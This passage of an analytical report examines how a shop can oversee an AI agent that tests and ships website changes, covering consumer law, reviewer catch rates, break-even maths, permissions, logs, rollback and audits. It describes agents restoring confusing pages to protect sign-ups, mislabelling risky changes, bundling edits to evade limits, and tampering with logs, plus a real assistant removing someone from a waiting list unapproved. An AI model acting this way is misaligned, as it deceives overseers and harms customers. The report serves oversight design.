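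A seller that is responsible for a mistake doesn't always have to honour it. If the agent's code charges $6 for a $60 order, many legal systems let the seller cancel when the buyer knew, or obviously should have known, that the price was wrong. A smaller error may not meet that test, because customers could plausibly mistake it for a sale. William Fry notes that the EU proposal would leave the validity of contracts to national law, so the answer could differ for customers in France and Germany.

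### What a page may and may not do

Consumer law mostly concerns what a page does to customers, whoever or whatever designed it. The main EU text is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It covers every kind of trader, including traders outside the EU that target people inside it, according to the introduction to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The example shop would therefore have to comply if it were in the United States and targeted customers in France.

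A practice is unfair under the directive if it falls short of the care and honesty that customers can reasonably expect from a trader, and if it materially distorts, or is likely to materially distort, the average consumer's economic behaviour. The directive also bans misleading and aggressive practices, and lists some that are always unfair, such as falsely claiming that an offer is about to end.

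The law still applies to a change that is run as a test. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that giving wrong information to a single customer can be a misleading practice, even if the company didn't mean to mislead. A false countdown shown to 5% of the shop's visitors for one day reaches 1,000 people. Releasing it in stages limits the harm but doesn't make the countdown lawful.

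A test can supply evidence against the shop, because a change in what people buy is close to the directive's second condition. A gain alone doesn't prove a change is unfair, because the shorter checkout form also leads more people to buy, by removing a nuisance. But if moving the delivery charge to the last page raised spending as much as StubHub's late fees did, the shop would struggle to argue that the design made no difference. William Fry reports that the proposed act would let courts and authorities order a business to disclose how an online practice is designed and operates, subject to protection for trade secrets. They might well ask for an agent's experiment records first.

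Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act explicitly bans deceptive design, but it applies only to online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, and not to a shop that sells only its own goods. It also excludes practices already covered by the 2005 directive or EU data-protection law. The proposed act would fill the gap, according to *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. Article 10 of the act uses similar wording but would apply to every trader with an online interface.

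A list of designs that are unfair in all circumstances would accompany Article 10. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Publishes Long-awaited Digital Fairness Act* (2026) gives examples such as false claims that stock is running out, buttons that shame people for refusing an offer, and pre-ticked boxes. These specific bans suit a site agent better than a general test of fairness, because ordinary software can check for a pre-ticked box before a page goes live but can't easily check for a distortion of economic behaviour.

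An agent that keeps whatever changes increase sales may find designs that are not on the list. The Commission could add new ones without a new law, but only to the digital part of the list. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this power and argue that it should cover the whole list. As of December 2026, the act is still a proposal that the European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to agree on. Its rules would apply a year after it enters into force.

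### Amazon's $2.5 billion settlement

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 also requires online sellers of automatically renewing subscriptions to disclose the terms clearly, get the customer's informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to cancel.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon under both laws in June 2023, accusing it of enrolling people in Prime, its paid membership, without their consent and making it hard to cancel. According to the FTC, Amazon's leaders slowed or rejected changes that would have made cancelling easier, because they hurt the company's profits.

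In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that Amazon had broken the 2010 act by collecting billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. Days later, after the trial had begun, Amazon settled for $2.5 billion, made up of a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers. Amazon also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel. It admitted no wrongdoing, and because the case settled, no court decided whether the cancellation process was unlawful.

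Amazon's managers allegedly weighed making pages clearer against the money Amazon would lose. A site agent with sign-ups as its primary metric would make the same choice without any human discussion. It would test a clearer page, record that sign-ups fell, and restore the confusing one. The owner might never learn of this, even though it would be in the records.

### One delivery charge under several laws

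If the shop's agent moves the delivery charge to the last page, as in the earlier example, the rules for that change could differ from place to place.

In the UK, the CMA tells businesses that prices should include all unavoidable charges, so the change would probably break the rules if every customer has to pay for delivery. The EU proposal would ban drip pricing, the practice of revealing charges bit by bit. Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes an exception for charges that depend on the details of the transaction. A delivery charge that varies with the customer's address might qualify, but a flat charge seems less likely to.

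California's law on hidden fees, in force since July 2024, requires advertised prices to include mandatory charges but exempts the actual cost of shipping goods. The FTC's rule on hidden fees, in force since May 2025, covers only tickets for live events and short-term lodging, so it would apply to StubHub's old design but not the example shop's. The agent could therefore use the same code to run a test that is lawful for Californian visitors but unlawful for British ones. If its policy is only to obey the law, the agent has to work this out itself. A policy that forbids moving any charge later in the checkout would be safe everywhere.

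### Rules on automated decisions

Several laws give people rights when a machine makes a decision about them. These laws mostly don't require a human reviewer for a site agent, because they apply to decisions with serious consequences for a particular person.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions such as when they have given explicit consent. The shorter checkout form affects nobody that seriously. But in their guidelines (2018), Europe's data-protection authorities accept that some targeted marketing could have such an effect, such as repeatedly showing high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty. An agent that learned which visitors respond to pressure, and pressured only them, might fall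 under Article 22.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act sounds more relevant. Since February 2025, it has prohibited AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, or that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The distortion can be the system's objective or merely its effect, so the ban doesn't require intent. But it applies only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. An unwanted $3 extra on an order probably wouldn't count, even if 4,000 people paid it, but a page that led people to take on debts they couldn't repay might.

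Article 14 of the same act requires human oversight, but only for high-risk systems. The act lists hiring and checks on whether people can repay a loan as high-risk uses, but not running a shop's website. A 2026 amendment postponed the requirement to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

From 1 January 2027, rules from California's privacy regulator will require businesses to provide notice and, in many cases, a way to opt out when software makes a significant decision about someone's finances, housing, education, work or healthcare. The rules don't apply if a person is really involved in the decision, meaning that they understand the software's output, analyse it, and have the authority to change the result.

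The table applies these laws to the shorter checkout form and to a new feature in which the agent decides, without human involvement, which customers may pay in instalments.

| Law | Shorter checkout form | Automatic decisions on instalments |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (EU) | Applies, but the form isn't unfair | Applies to how the shop presents the offer |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 (EU) | Doesn't apply to a shop selling its own goods | Doesn't apply |
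| FTC Act, Section 5 (US) | Applies, but the form isn't unfair or deceptive | Applies to how the shop presents the offer |
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Doesn't apply | Probably applies to refusals |
| AI Act, Article 5 (EU) | Doesn't apply | Applies only to harmful manipulation |
| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | Doesn't apply | Applies from December 2027 if the agent assesses creditworthiness |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Don't apply | Apply from January 2027 |

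None of these laws requires a person to approve an ordinary page change before it goes live. An owner who wants to avoid such a requirement has a reason not to let the agent handle credit, even if the instalment feature might increase sales.

### Testing prices on customers

Prices are easy to test, and customers care a lot about them. In December 2025, Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, and its partners published an investigation of Instacart, a grocery delivery company. Volunteers had added the same goods from the same shops to their baskets at the same time. About three quarters of the products appeared at more than one price, and some customers saw a price as much as 23% higher than others did. Instacart replied that the tests were random and didn't use customers' personal data, and it ended them within two weeks.

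Reuters reported that the FTC had opened an inquiry into Instacart's pricing. That same month, Instacart agreed to pay $60 million in refunds to settle FTC claims about its advertising and free trials, not its price tests. Customers' anger seems to have ended the tests before any court or regulator ruled on them.

An invented price test at the example shop shows what people may have objected to. For two weeks, half the visitors see prices 10% higher. The average order in that group rises to $66, and the conversion rate falls from 3% to 2.8%. The higher prices bring in $258,720 and the lower ones $252,000, though a gap this small could be luck. Unlike the test of the shorter form, this one charges some customers more for the same goods. The 3,920 customers who buy at the higher prices pay a total of $23,520 more than they would have paid in the other group.

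Since November 2025, New York has required businesses to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" with some algorithmic prices, and the state can seek up to $1,000 per violation. EU law requires online traders to tell customers when automated decision-making has personalised a price. A purely random test like Instacart's appears to fall outside both rules, because it doesn't use anything about the customer to choose the price. It is less clear whether New York's rule would cover a test that uses an account number to keep each customer on the same price. New York's notice also doesn't show whether a customer's price is higher or lower than other people's.

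The proposed Digital Fairness Act would go slightly beyond disclosure. It would prohibit prices based on profiling if they are likely to cause harm and the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, traders wouldn't have to collect extra data to find out, which narrows the ban. A site agent could narrow it further. If the agent found that visitors with certain browsing habits accept higher prices, and many of those visitors were vulnerable, the owner would not know. Critics and supporters will presumably argue over whether a trader counts as knowing what an agent has inferred.

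### Should visitors know they are in an experiment?

Instacart's customers were also angry because nobody had told them about the tests. The best-known dispute over undisclosed testing concerns Facebook. In *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion through Social Networks* (2014), Kramer, Guillory and Hancock describe a week in January 2012 when Facebook hid some of the positive or negative posts from the feeds of 689,003 users. Those who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. The effect was tiny, but many people were appalled that Facebook had tried to alter users' moods without asking them.

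The researchers treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as consent. The journal later published a statement of concern that the study may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. The journal added that Facebook, as a private company, didn't have to follow the US rules for research on human subjects. Most shops don't have to follow them either. In the EU, a shop may need a visitor's permission to store the cookie that keeps them in the same test group, but that permission isn't agreement to a particular experiment.

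Some of the objection may be to experiments themselves. *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist and either prints it on their badges or hangs it on the wall. People generally found both policies acceptable, but they were less willing to accept a director who randomly assigned patients to one or the other to see which saved more lives.

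By that reasoning, a shop that imposes an untested form on everyone may attract fewer complaints than one that checks whether the form works. But Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn dispute the finding in *Critical Condition* (2020), reporting that people judged a company's experiment about as acceptable as the worse of its two policies. They argue that people disliked Facebook's study because they dislike companies that make their users sad, and that the random assignment added little to that dislike.

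The two studies give different advice about ordinary changes. The first implies that a test of two harmless versions would trouble people, and the second implies that it would not. They agree about harmful changes. An owner who would be ashamed to show a version to every customer cannot defend showing it to a random half of them.

Telling visitors about each test as it happens would spoil many of the results, because people may behave differently when they know a page is an experiment. A shop could instead explain in an easily found notice that it tests its design, list the kinds of change it tests, and publish the results afterwards. A general notice protects visitors much less when a test could cost some of them money, such as by charging different prices. In that case, the shop could offer everyone the lowest tested price at the checkout or refund the difference when the test ends. In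 the invented price test, the refund would cost $23,520, more than three times the extra revenue from the higher price.

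## When is human review of each change worth its cost?

A shop can legally ship most page changes without human approval, so the owner has to decide whether review is worthwhile. Review takes a person's time and delays good changes as well as bad ones. It catches some mistakes, but how many depends on the reviewer and their workload.

### What faster testing is worth

One argument for dropping review is that a business should try more ideas sooner. The long delay in testing longer ad headlines on Bing cost Microsoft more than $50 million, and nobody knew beforehand that this idea should have had priority.

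*A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) examines how a business should run experiments when most of its gains might come from either typical ideas or rare, large successes. A distribution has fat tails when extreme results are much more common than a bell curve predicts. If the tails are not too fat, a few large, sensitive tests work best. If they are very fat, the business should try many ideas in small tests, because a small sample is enough to reveal a very large success, as a 2019 version of the paper explains.

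The example shop might choose between running 17 three-week tests a year and running 70 five-day tests. Suppose the 17 best ideas each have a 10% chance of raising the conversion rate by 5%, and the next 53 each have a 3% chance (all invented figures). The long tests detect 80% of the real improvements, so the shop finds about 1.4 improvements a year. The short tests detect only 29%, so it finds about 0.9, despite trying four times as many ideas.

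Suppose that one idea in a hundred raises the conversion rate by 20%, and nobody can tell which. Either kind of test would almost certainly detect it, so how soon the shop finds it depends only on how many ideas it tests. The shop would find such an idea about every six years with long tests and every 17 months with short ones. An agent makes short tests easier to keep up because it can supply the 70 ideas a year they need, but a shop can't tell how common such large effects are until it has run a lot of tests.

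Young companies also seem to benefit from testing. Koning, Hasan and Chatterji (2022), in *Experimentation and Start-up Performance*, followed high-technology start-ups and found that the relatively few that adopted A/B testing improved their performance by 30% to 100% after a year of using it. The sample covered more than 35,000 companies founded between 2008 and 2013, according to the news article *Scientific approach to testing ideas helps startups fail and scale faster* (2021). In a 2019 working paper, Koning and colleagues reported that younger companies that used A/B testing failed faster, and older ones that used it were more likely to grow large.

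The companies chose when to start testing, so these figures could overstate its effect. For example, hiring a good product manager may lead a start-up both to begin testing and to grow faster. The result also supports testing in general, which a shop can do with or without a reviewer. Companies with experienced managers gained more from testing, which is some reason to keep a capable person involved.

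### The site that never changes

A business can also lose by leaving its site alone. In *Why Your Website Should Never Stop Changing* (August 2026), Pierre Burgy argues that the real risk is a site that never changes, because it slowly stops matching the company and nobody notices. Burgy co-founded Fimo, a product whose agents maintain websites, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. He gives no figures for how much a business loses by neglecting its site.

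Burgy's account of Fimo's users is more persuasive, because it doesn't help his sales pitch. His team set out to make websites fully autonomous, but users hesitated. He thinks this was because a website has no single owner and each person involved wants to hand over different parts, not because users distrusted the agents.

He divides the work into three kinds. Most of it is chores with clear rules, such as repairing dead links and compressing images, which people are glad to hand over. A small part is judgement about how the site should feel, which they would never delegate. Whether they would hand over the rest depends on the person. For example, a developer may see making dark mode the default as a one-line edit, while the designer sees it as a decision about the brand.

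Fimo also sets deadlines, and if nobody responds in time, the agent goes ahead. This limits delays, but an owner who doesn't respond may have read the proposal and been content with it, or may have been on holiday. If the owner never responds, deployment is unmonitored in practice, even if the settings describe it differently. The rule is reasonable for fixing a dead link but much less so for changing the checkout.

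Burgy compares an autonomous site with a frozen one and leaves out the cases in between. If an owner approves changes every Monday, the site keeps improving, and each improvement arrives at most a week late.

### More changes than people can read

Review has already become the slow step in software companies. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can inspect before it joins the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI, and the company met it in ten months.

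| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, and most of the extra work went into approvals without comment.

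The code did not visibly get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The lost human reviews may have been catching few faults, or the automated reviews may have caught the same ones. There may also be damage that these measures miss, such as code that nobody understands well enough to repair. He et al. conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

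Other data on review are mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, reports that 79.0% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI got no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that people reviewed AI pull requests less often than other pull requests, typically by 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the data by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

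Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. With three generations of AI tools, developers saved 180% more code changes but worked on only 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases. The researchers explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra output from AI is a poor substitute for human effort. For a single stage with equal weights (an assumption made here for simplicity), the model is

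Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is what arrives from the previous stage, H is human effort, and Y is what comes out. Start with all three at 1. Doubling X raises Y by 21%, and even an unlimited X raises it by only 26%. Doubling the human effort as well would double Y.

Removing the reviewer would therefore speed up releases but might not produce much of value. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four app marketplaces they studied, but no increase in total use. The extra apps may be worse, in which case the human stages were holding back software that few people wanted, or people may need time to find them.

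*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) develops a general theory of this problem. A business automates a task when an AI system can do it for less than a person's wage, and checks the result only when checking costs less than the business is willing to pay. The cost of automating is falling faster than the cost of checking, so a growing share of work is cheap to produce but too expensive to check. In the shop, an agent might write a new returns page for a dollar. A person needs half an hour to compare the page with the shop's actual policy, and finding out whether it makes customers less loyal takes a holdout group and more than a year.

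The theory is a model and doesn't measure how often businesses skip checks. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* reports that Catalini expects skipped checks to add up to hidden risk. Catalini also worries that junior staff will lose the routine work that teaches them to judge results, which would leave fewer people able to do reviews.

Review is less of a burden for the example shop than for these software companies. The shop's traffic allows 17 sensitive tests a year, or 70 quick ones, and reviewing 70 tests at half an hour each would take 35 hours. Traffic therefore limits the number of tests long before reviewers' time does. Review would become a bottleneck only if the agent also shipped many repairs and small edits without a test.

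### How much reviewers catch

A review is useful only if the reviewer notices problems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Anthropic published the figure while promoting an automatic check that replaces those requests, so it had an interest in making human approval look weak.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 3% of requests were harmful and users caught every one, they would also approve 97%. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides a better measure. They did coding work, and one permission request per session contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

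The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a shop owner would. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. He et al. cite older automation research warning that people rely too much on a system when they can't keep up with what they supervise, and the falling catch rate fits that pattern.

People seem to review larger decisions more carefully. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections must reflect taste, but a plan gives the reviewer something to disagree with. A proposed page change, shown with pictures of the old and new versions, is closer to a plan than to a single command.

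Experience also changes how people supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupt the agent rises from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users watch the work and step in when needed. That may be true of programmers who watch the agent as it works, but a shop owner who is asleep at the time can't interrupt it.

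### A break-even rule

These quantities can go into one calculation. Let p be the chance that a change does harm, L the loss if it goes live, and d the chance that the reviewer catches it. Let c be the cost of the reviewer's time and w the cost of making the change wait. Without review, the expected loss is pL. With review, a harmful change still gets through with probability 1 − d, so the expected cost is

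p(1 − d)L + c + w

Review is worth its cost when this is less than pL, which simplifies to

p × d × L > c + w

Suppose p is 5% and d is 60%. The reviewer spends half an hour at $80 an hour, so c is $40. An average change would raise the shop's $36,000 of daily sales by 0.2%, and approval takes a day, so w is $72. Review pays if L exceeds ($40 + $72) / 0.03, or about $3,700. An owner who approves changes only on Mondays makes them wait three and a half days on average, which raises the threshold to about $9,700.

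The result is very sensitive to how well the reviewer pays attention.

| Chance that the reviewer catches the harm | Loss above which review pays |
|---|---|
| 60% (the illustration) | $3,700 |
| 17% (Anthropic's testers early in a session) | $13,200 |
| 13.6% (all the testers) | $16,500 |
| 5% (testers after 50 or more requests) | $44,800 |

The table uses the same assumed cost for poor and good reviews. An owner who approves everything in ten seconds adds almost no labor cost, but the review still delays the changes by a day, and with a 5% catch rate the threshold is still $28,800.

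The loss L from a faulty change depends on how quickly the shop can undo it. The fault that hid the size menu cost $750 when software reversed it promptly and $108,000 when it ran at full traffic for six days. With the illustrative values, a $112 review would save an average of about $22 in the first case and $3,240 in the second.

Reviewing fewer changes properly can therefore be better. Suppose the agent makes 100 changes, each with a 5% chance of being harmful. Ten of them would cost $50,000 each if harmful, and the other 90 would cost $500 each. A hurried reviewer who looks at all 100 and catches 15% of the harmful changes saves about $4,100 on average. A reviewer who spends the same hours on the ten riskiest changes and catches 60% of the harmful ones among them saves $15,000 on average. This works only if someone can identify those ten changes in advance.

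The rule doesn't account for good changes that reviewers reject. If they wrongly reject 5% of the harmless ones, and each would have brought in $72 a day for a year, those rejections cost an average of about $1,250 per review and raise the threshold from $3,700 to about $45,000. This may be the best argument against review, because people are bad at predicting what will sell. The argument is weaker if reviewers stick to what they can judge, such as whether a page is misleading, illegal or broken, and rely on the test to measure sales.

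### Losses the rule leaves out

An owner who uses the rule will naturally count only the shop's own losses. If the pre-ticked box adds an unwanted $3 extra to 12 orders a day, and one customer in five gets a refund, customers lose about $10,500 a year, which the shop receives as revenue. L is then negative for the shop, so under the rule, paying someone to look for such boxes isn't worthwhile. If L included the customers' losses, it would be well above $3,700 and review would be worth its cost.

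*AI Debt* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, similarly argues that in office work the person who uses AI saves time, while colleagues, clients and judges have to check and correct the result. Fines and refunds make the business pay for some of the harm, but only if someone discovers it.

A reviewer who works for the shop and has the same sales targets as the agent may notice the pre-ticked box and approve it anyway, so adding customers' losses to L isn't enough. For harms that earn the business money, d depends on what the owner has told the reviewer to reject.

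The rule also relies on averages, which are a poor guide to rare disasters. A 5% chance of losing $4,000 and a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $2 million both cost $200 on average. The shop would barely notice the first loss, but the second equals eight weeks of sales and might close it. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions in its sample of nearly a million.

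A good record doesn't justify dropping review either, unless it is very long. With $2 million at stake and the other values unchanged, review costs more than it saves only if the chance of disaster per change is below about one in 11,000. If an agent has made n changes without a disaster, that chance could still be as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence. To show that it is below the threshold, the owner would need about 32,000 changes in a row without a disaster, which would take more than six years at 100 a week. A new model or a new set of permissions would restart the count.

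## What oversight could replace review of each change?

A person who reviews a change may notice that a page is broken, that it misleads customers, that it breaks the law, or that the agent has misread its own test. No single measure can catch all of these problems, so a shop that stops reviewing each change needs several measures, each of which will still miss some problems.

### Deciding what the agent may touch

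Permissions deal with mistakes that no later check can repair. The owner can sort changes by whether the shop can undo them and whether they could make customers lose money, rights or personal data.

| | Customers have little to lose | Customers could lose money, rights or data |
|---|---|---|
| The shop can undo it in seconds | Ships alone, such as new button wording | Needs approval, such as offering a paid extra |
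| The shop can't undo it | Needs approval, such as a newsletter to everyone | Forbidden, such as deleting order records |

GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a case from August 2026 in which an AI assistant changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval, and couldn't reverse the removal.

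Governments have begun to recommend this kind of sorting. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners abroad, covers risks from excessive access, poor design, unexpected behaviour and unclear accountability. Cybersecurity Dive quotes its advice to require human approval "where the cost of error is high", for example before an agent deletes critical records. Singapore's framework for AI agents also treats reversibility as a risk factor, according to Mondaq. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* explains that businesses should limit agents' tools and data and define the points at which a person must approve. Trials of these recommendations are hard to find.

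The agent shouldn't decide which class a change belongs to, because it could describe a paid extra as a layout change. In its standard for government agents, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency wants limits built into the decision logic so that agents can't bypass approvals. In the shop, ordinary software could assign the class from the files, settings and page elements a change touches, and send any change it can't classify to the owner.

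Permissions apply to each change separately, so a series of harmless changes can add up to something harmful. Twenty permitted edits might each make the returns link slightly smaller or move it further down the page, until few customers can find it. The owner could catch this by comparing the whole site every few months with the last version they approved.

A business can also widen an agent's permissions as its record improves. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that lets some code changes through without human review. Much of Meta's AI-written code comes from "runbooks", standing instructions for one kind of task, such as removing unused code. A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and people rarely reversed or rejected them. Meta blocks some runbooks permanently. However,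 60 days without an incident is weak evidence that a runbook won't cause a rare disaster.

### Checks before a customer sees the page

Fixing the success criteria in advance protects against false wins. Before the first visitor enters a test, the system records the primary metric, the guardrails, the sample size, the stopping rule and any visitors it will exclude. The agent can't edit this record, and an ordinary program uses it to decide whether to ship or drop the change. Meta audits finished sessions for broken rules, whereas this approach prevents the agent from acting on a result that breaks the recorded rules.

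The agent could still retest an idea after it fails. A useless change has a 2.5% chance of winning one test but a 22% chance of winning at least one of ten, so the record has to include every attempt. Fixed criteria also don't correct a badly chosen metric, such as conversion rate in a test of the 25% discount.

Automatic checks test the page itself for faults. They need few resources to run and produce the same result every time, so they suit rules that someone can state exactly.

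| Check | What the software does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Fills test baskets and compares each total with the price list | A correct price that the page presents misleadingly |
| Legal text | Locks the returns policy and compares time limits on other pages with it | A promise without a number, such as "return it whenever you like" |
| Accessibility | Tests image descriptions, colour contrast and use without a mouse | A description that exists but makes no sense |
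| Deceptive design | Looks for pre-ticked boxes, countdowns with no real end date, and stock warnings that contradict the inventory | Tricks that nobody has put on the list |

The agent shouldn't write these checks alone. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites research in which tests written by language models mirrored the errors of the model that wrote the code. For example, if the agent works from a free-delivery threshold of $50 when the real one is $75, it could publish the wrong figure and then write a test that confirms it. The test has to take the correct figure from a list that people maintain.

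### Limits while a change is live

Guardrails with automatic rollback catch faults that get past those checks, and work best on faults that show up quickly. If each visitor to the example shop views five pages, a change shown to 5% of visitors gets about 208 page views an hour. At the usual error rate of 0.2%, that produces one error every two or three hours. A fault that raises the rate to 5% would produce about ten an hour. Software that reverses a change after four errors in an hour will almost always catch this fault within the first hour, with a false alarm about once every six or seven weeks.

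Refunds are much harder to monitor. The shop's policy allows them to rise by half a percentage point, but a test that finds no significant rise hasn't shown that the true rise is below that limit. To be 95% confident of this, and to have an 80% chance of clearing a change that has no effect on refunds, each version needs about

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 0.84)² / m²

orders, where p is the normal refund rate and m is the limit. With p at 5% and m at half a point, that is about 23,500 orders, or 78 days at 300 a day. A limit of one full point would take about 20 days. A two-week test can therefore reveal a large jump in refunds, but the owner has to keep watching for smaller ones after the change ships.

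Limiting the number of simultaneous changes makes clashes rarer and problems easier to trace. With three changes live, only three pairs could clash, and if each change starts with 5% of visitors, together they reach at most 15%. Meta varies its limits with each runbook's record, and the most trusted runbooks can release up to 2,000 changes a day. An agent could get around a limit by packing ten edits into one change, so the shop should also require each change to have a single purpose.

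A stop control is for problems that nobody foresaw. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) expects authorised staff to be able to monitor an agent as it works, intervene, and pause or stop it. In the shop, the owner must be able to use the control, without the agent's help, to cancel the agent's access to every system, end its tests and restore the last approved version of the site.

Practice matters because a fault in any of these steps may go unnoticed until someone tries them. In a drill, the owner might find that a scheduled email still goes out after the agent has stopped, or that the only password is on a computer in the office. The shop takes in $25 a minute on average, so if the checkout is down, an owner who needs an hour to stop the agent loses about $1,400 more than one who needs five minutes.

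A stop control is useless if nobody is paying attention. The shop could therefore make the agent's permission to ship expire every Tuesday at noon unless the owner has signed off Monday's report. Unlike Fimo's deadlines, under which silence counts as consent, this rule stops the agent if the owner doesn't respond. That makes it harder for the shop to drift into leaving the agent unmonitored, although the owner can still sign a report without reading it.

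### Records, holdouts and complaints

Complete logs let people work out what happened and who was affected. They should include what visitors saw, the data behind each proposal, the model version, the test criteria and any approval. The agent's own description isn't enough because it may be wrong. The commentator jcmunera, who summarises the Australian-led guidance, recommends giving agents no write access to logs so they can't alter the evidence.

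The logs should also cover changes the agent dropped, such as a clearer subscription page that reduced sign-ups. Such cases will go unnoticed unless someone looks for them in the logs.

A long holdout shows whether many small wins add up to the total gain the agent reports. Suppose the agent reports that its changes over the past year have raised sales by a total of 20%. If the shop then keeps 5% of visitors on the old site for 90 days, it can measure the combined effect on the conversion rate to within about four percentage points. A result of 8% would mean most of the reported gain was luck or double counting. With a gain of 8%, the holdout would cost about $13,000 in lost sales. Harm to customer loyalty takes much longer to appear, as the earlier holdout example showed.

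Customers also need a way to complain that bypasses the agent, because an agent that answers customers could treat a complaint about its own change as routine or close it with a voucher. Each order confirmation could give an address where a person reads the messages, and software could attach to each complaint a list of the page versions the customer saw.

With that list, even a few complaints can be strong evidence. Suppose three customers complain about an unexpected charge, and all three saw a change that was shown to only 5% of customers. If the change had nothing to do with the charge, the chance that all three would have seen it is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. The evidence is weaker if the owner searched through many changes to find a match.

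### What a random audit can miss

Auditors look for problems that the agent and its builders didn't think to check for. An auditor should be someone who didn't set up the system and doesn't earn more when sales rise. A small shop might hire a freelance designer for a few days a year.

Suppose the agent ships 500 changes in a year, ten of which are harmful, and the auditor inspects a random 50. The chance that the sample contains at least one harmful change is

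1 − C(490, 50) / C(500, 50) ≈ 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This may sound reassuring, but on average the sample contains only one of the ten, and the other nine go unseen. If the auditor recognises 60% of the harmful changes they inspect, the chance of finding any at all falls to about 46%.

Random audits are better for estimating how common harmful changes are than for finding them. If 10 of 500 changes are harmful, an auditor would have to inspect about 130 to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and would typically miss seven of the ten. If the auditor inspects 50 changes and none is harmful, there could still be as many as 27 harmful ones among the 500, at 95% confidence.

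An auditor can find more harmful changes by concentrating on the riskiest ones. Suppose 10 of 500 changes are harmful. Software marks 100 of the 500 because they affect the checkout, charges or personal data, or because they produced an unusually large gain, and eight of the harmful changes are among those marked. If the auditor inspects 40 of the marked changes and 10 of the others, the 50 inspections will include about three harmful changes on average, with about a 99% chance of including at least one.

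The auditor inspects ten changes outside the marked group in case the marking is wrong. To estimate the total number of harmful changes, the auditor can count each one found in the marked group as 2.5 and each one found elsewhere as 40, because 40% of the marked group and 2.5% of the rest were inspected. The estimate will be rough, since a single harmful change found outside the marked group adds 40 to it.

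Large companies use statistical models to flag risky changes. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's model, which predicts which changes will cause severe faults so that the company can hold back a few risky ones instead of many safe ones. Adams and colleagues give an example in which flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. At that rate, if ten of 500 changes were harmful, an audit of the 50 flagged changes would include six of them.

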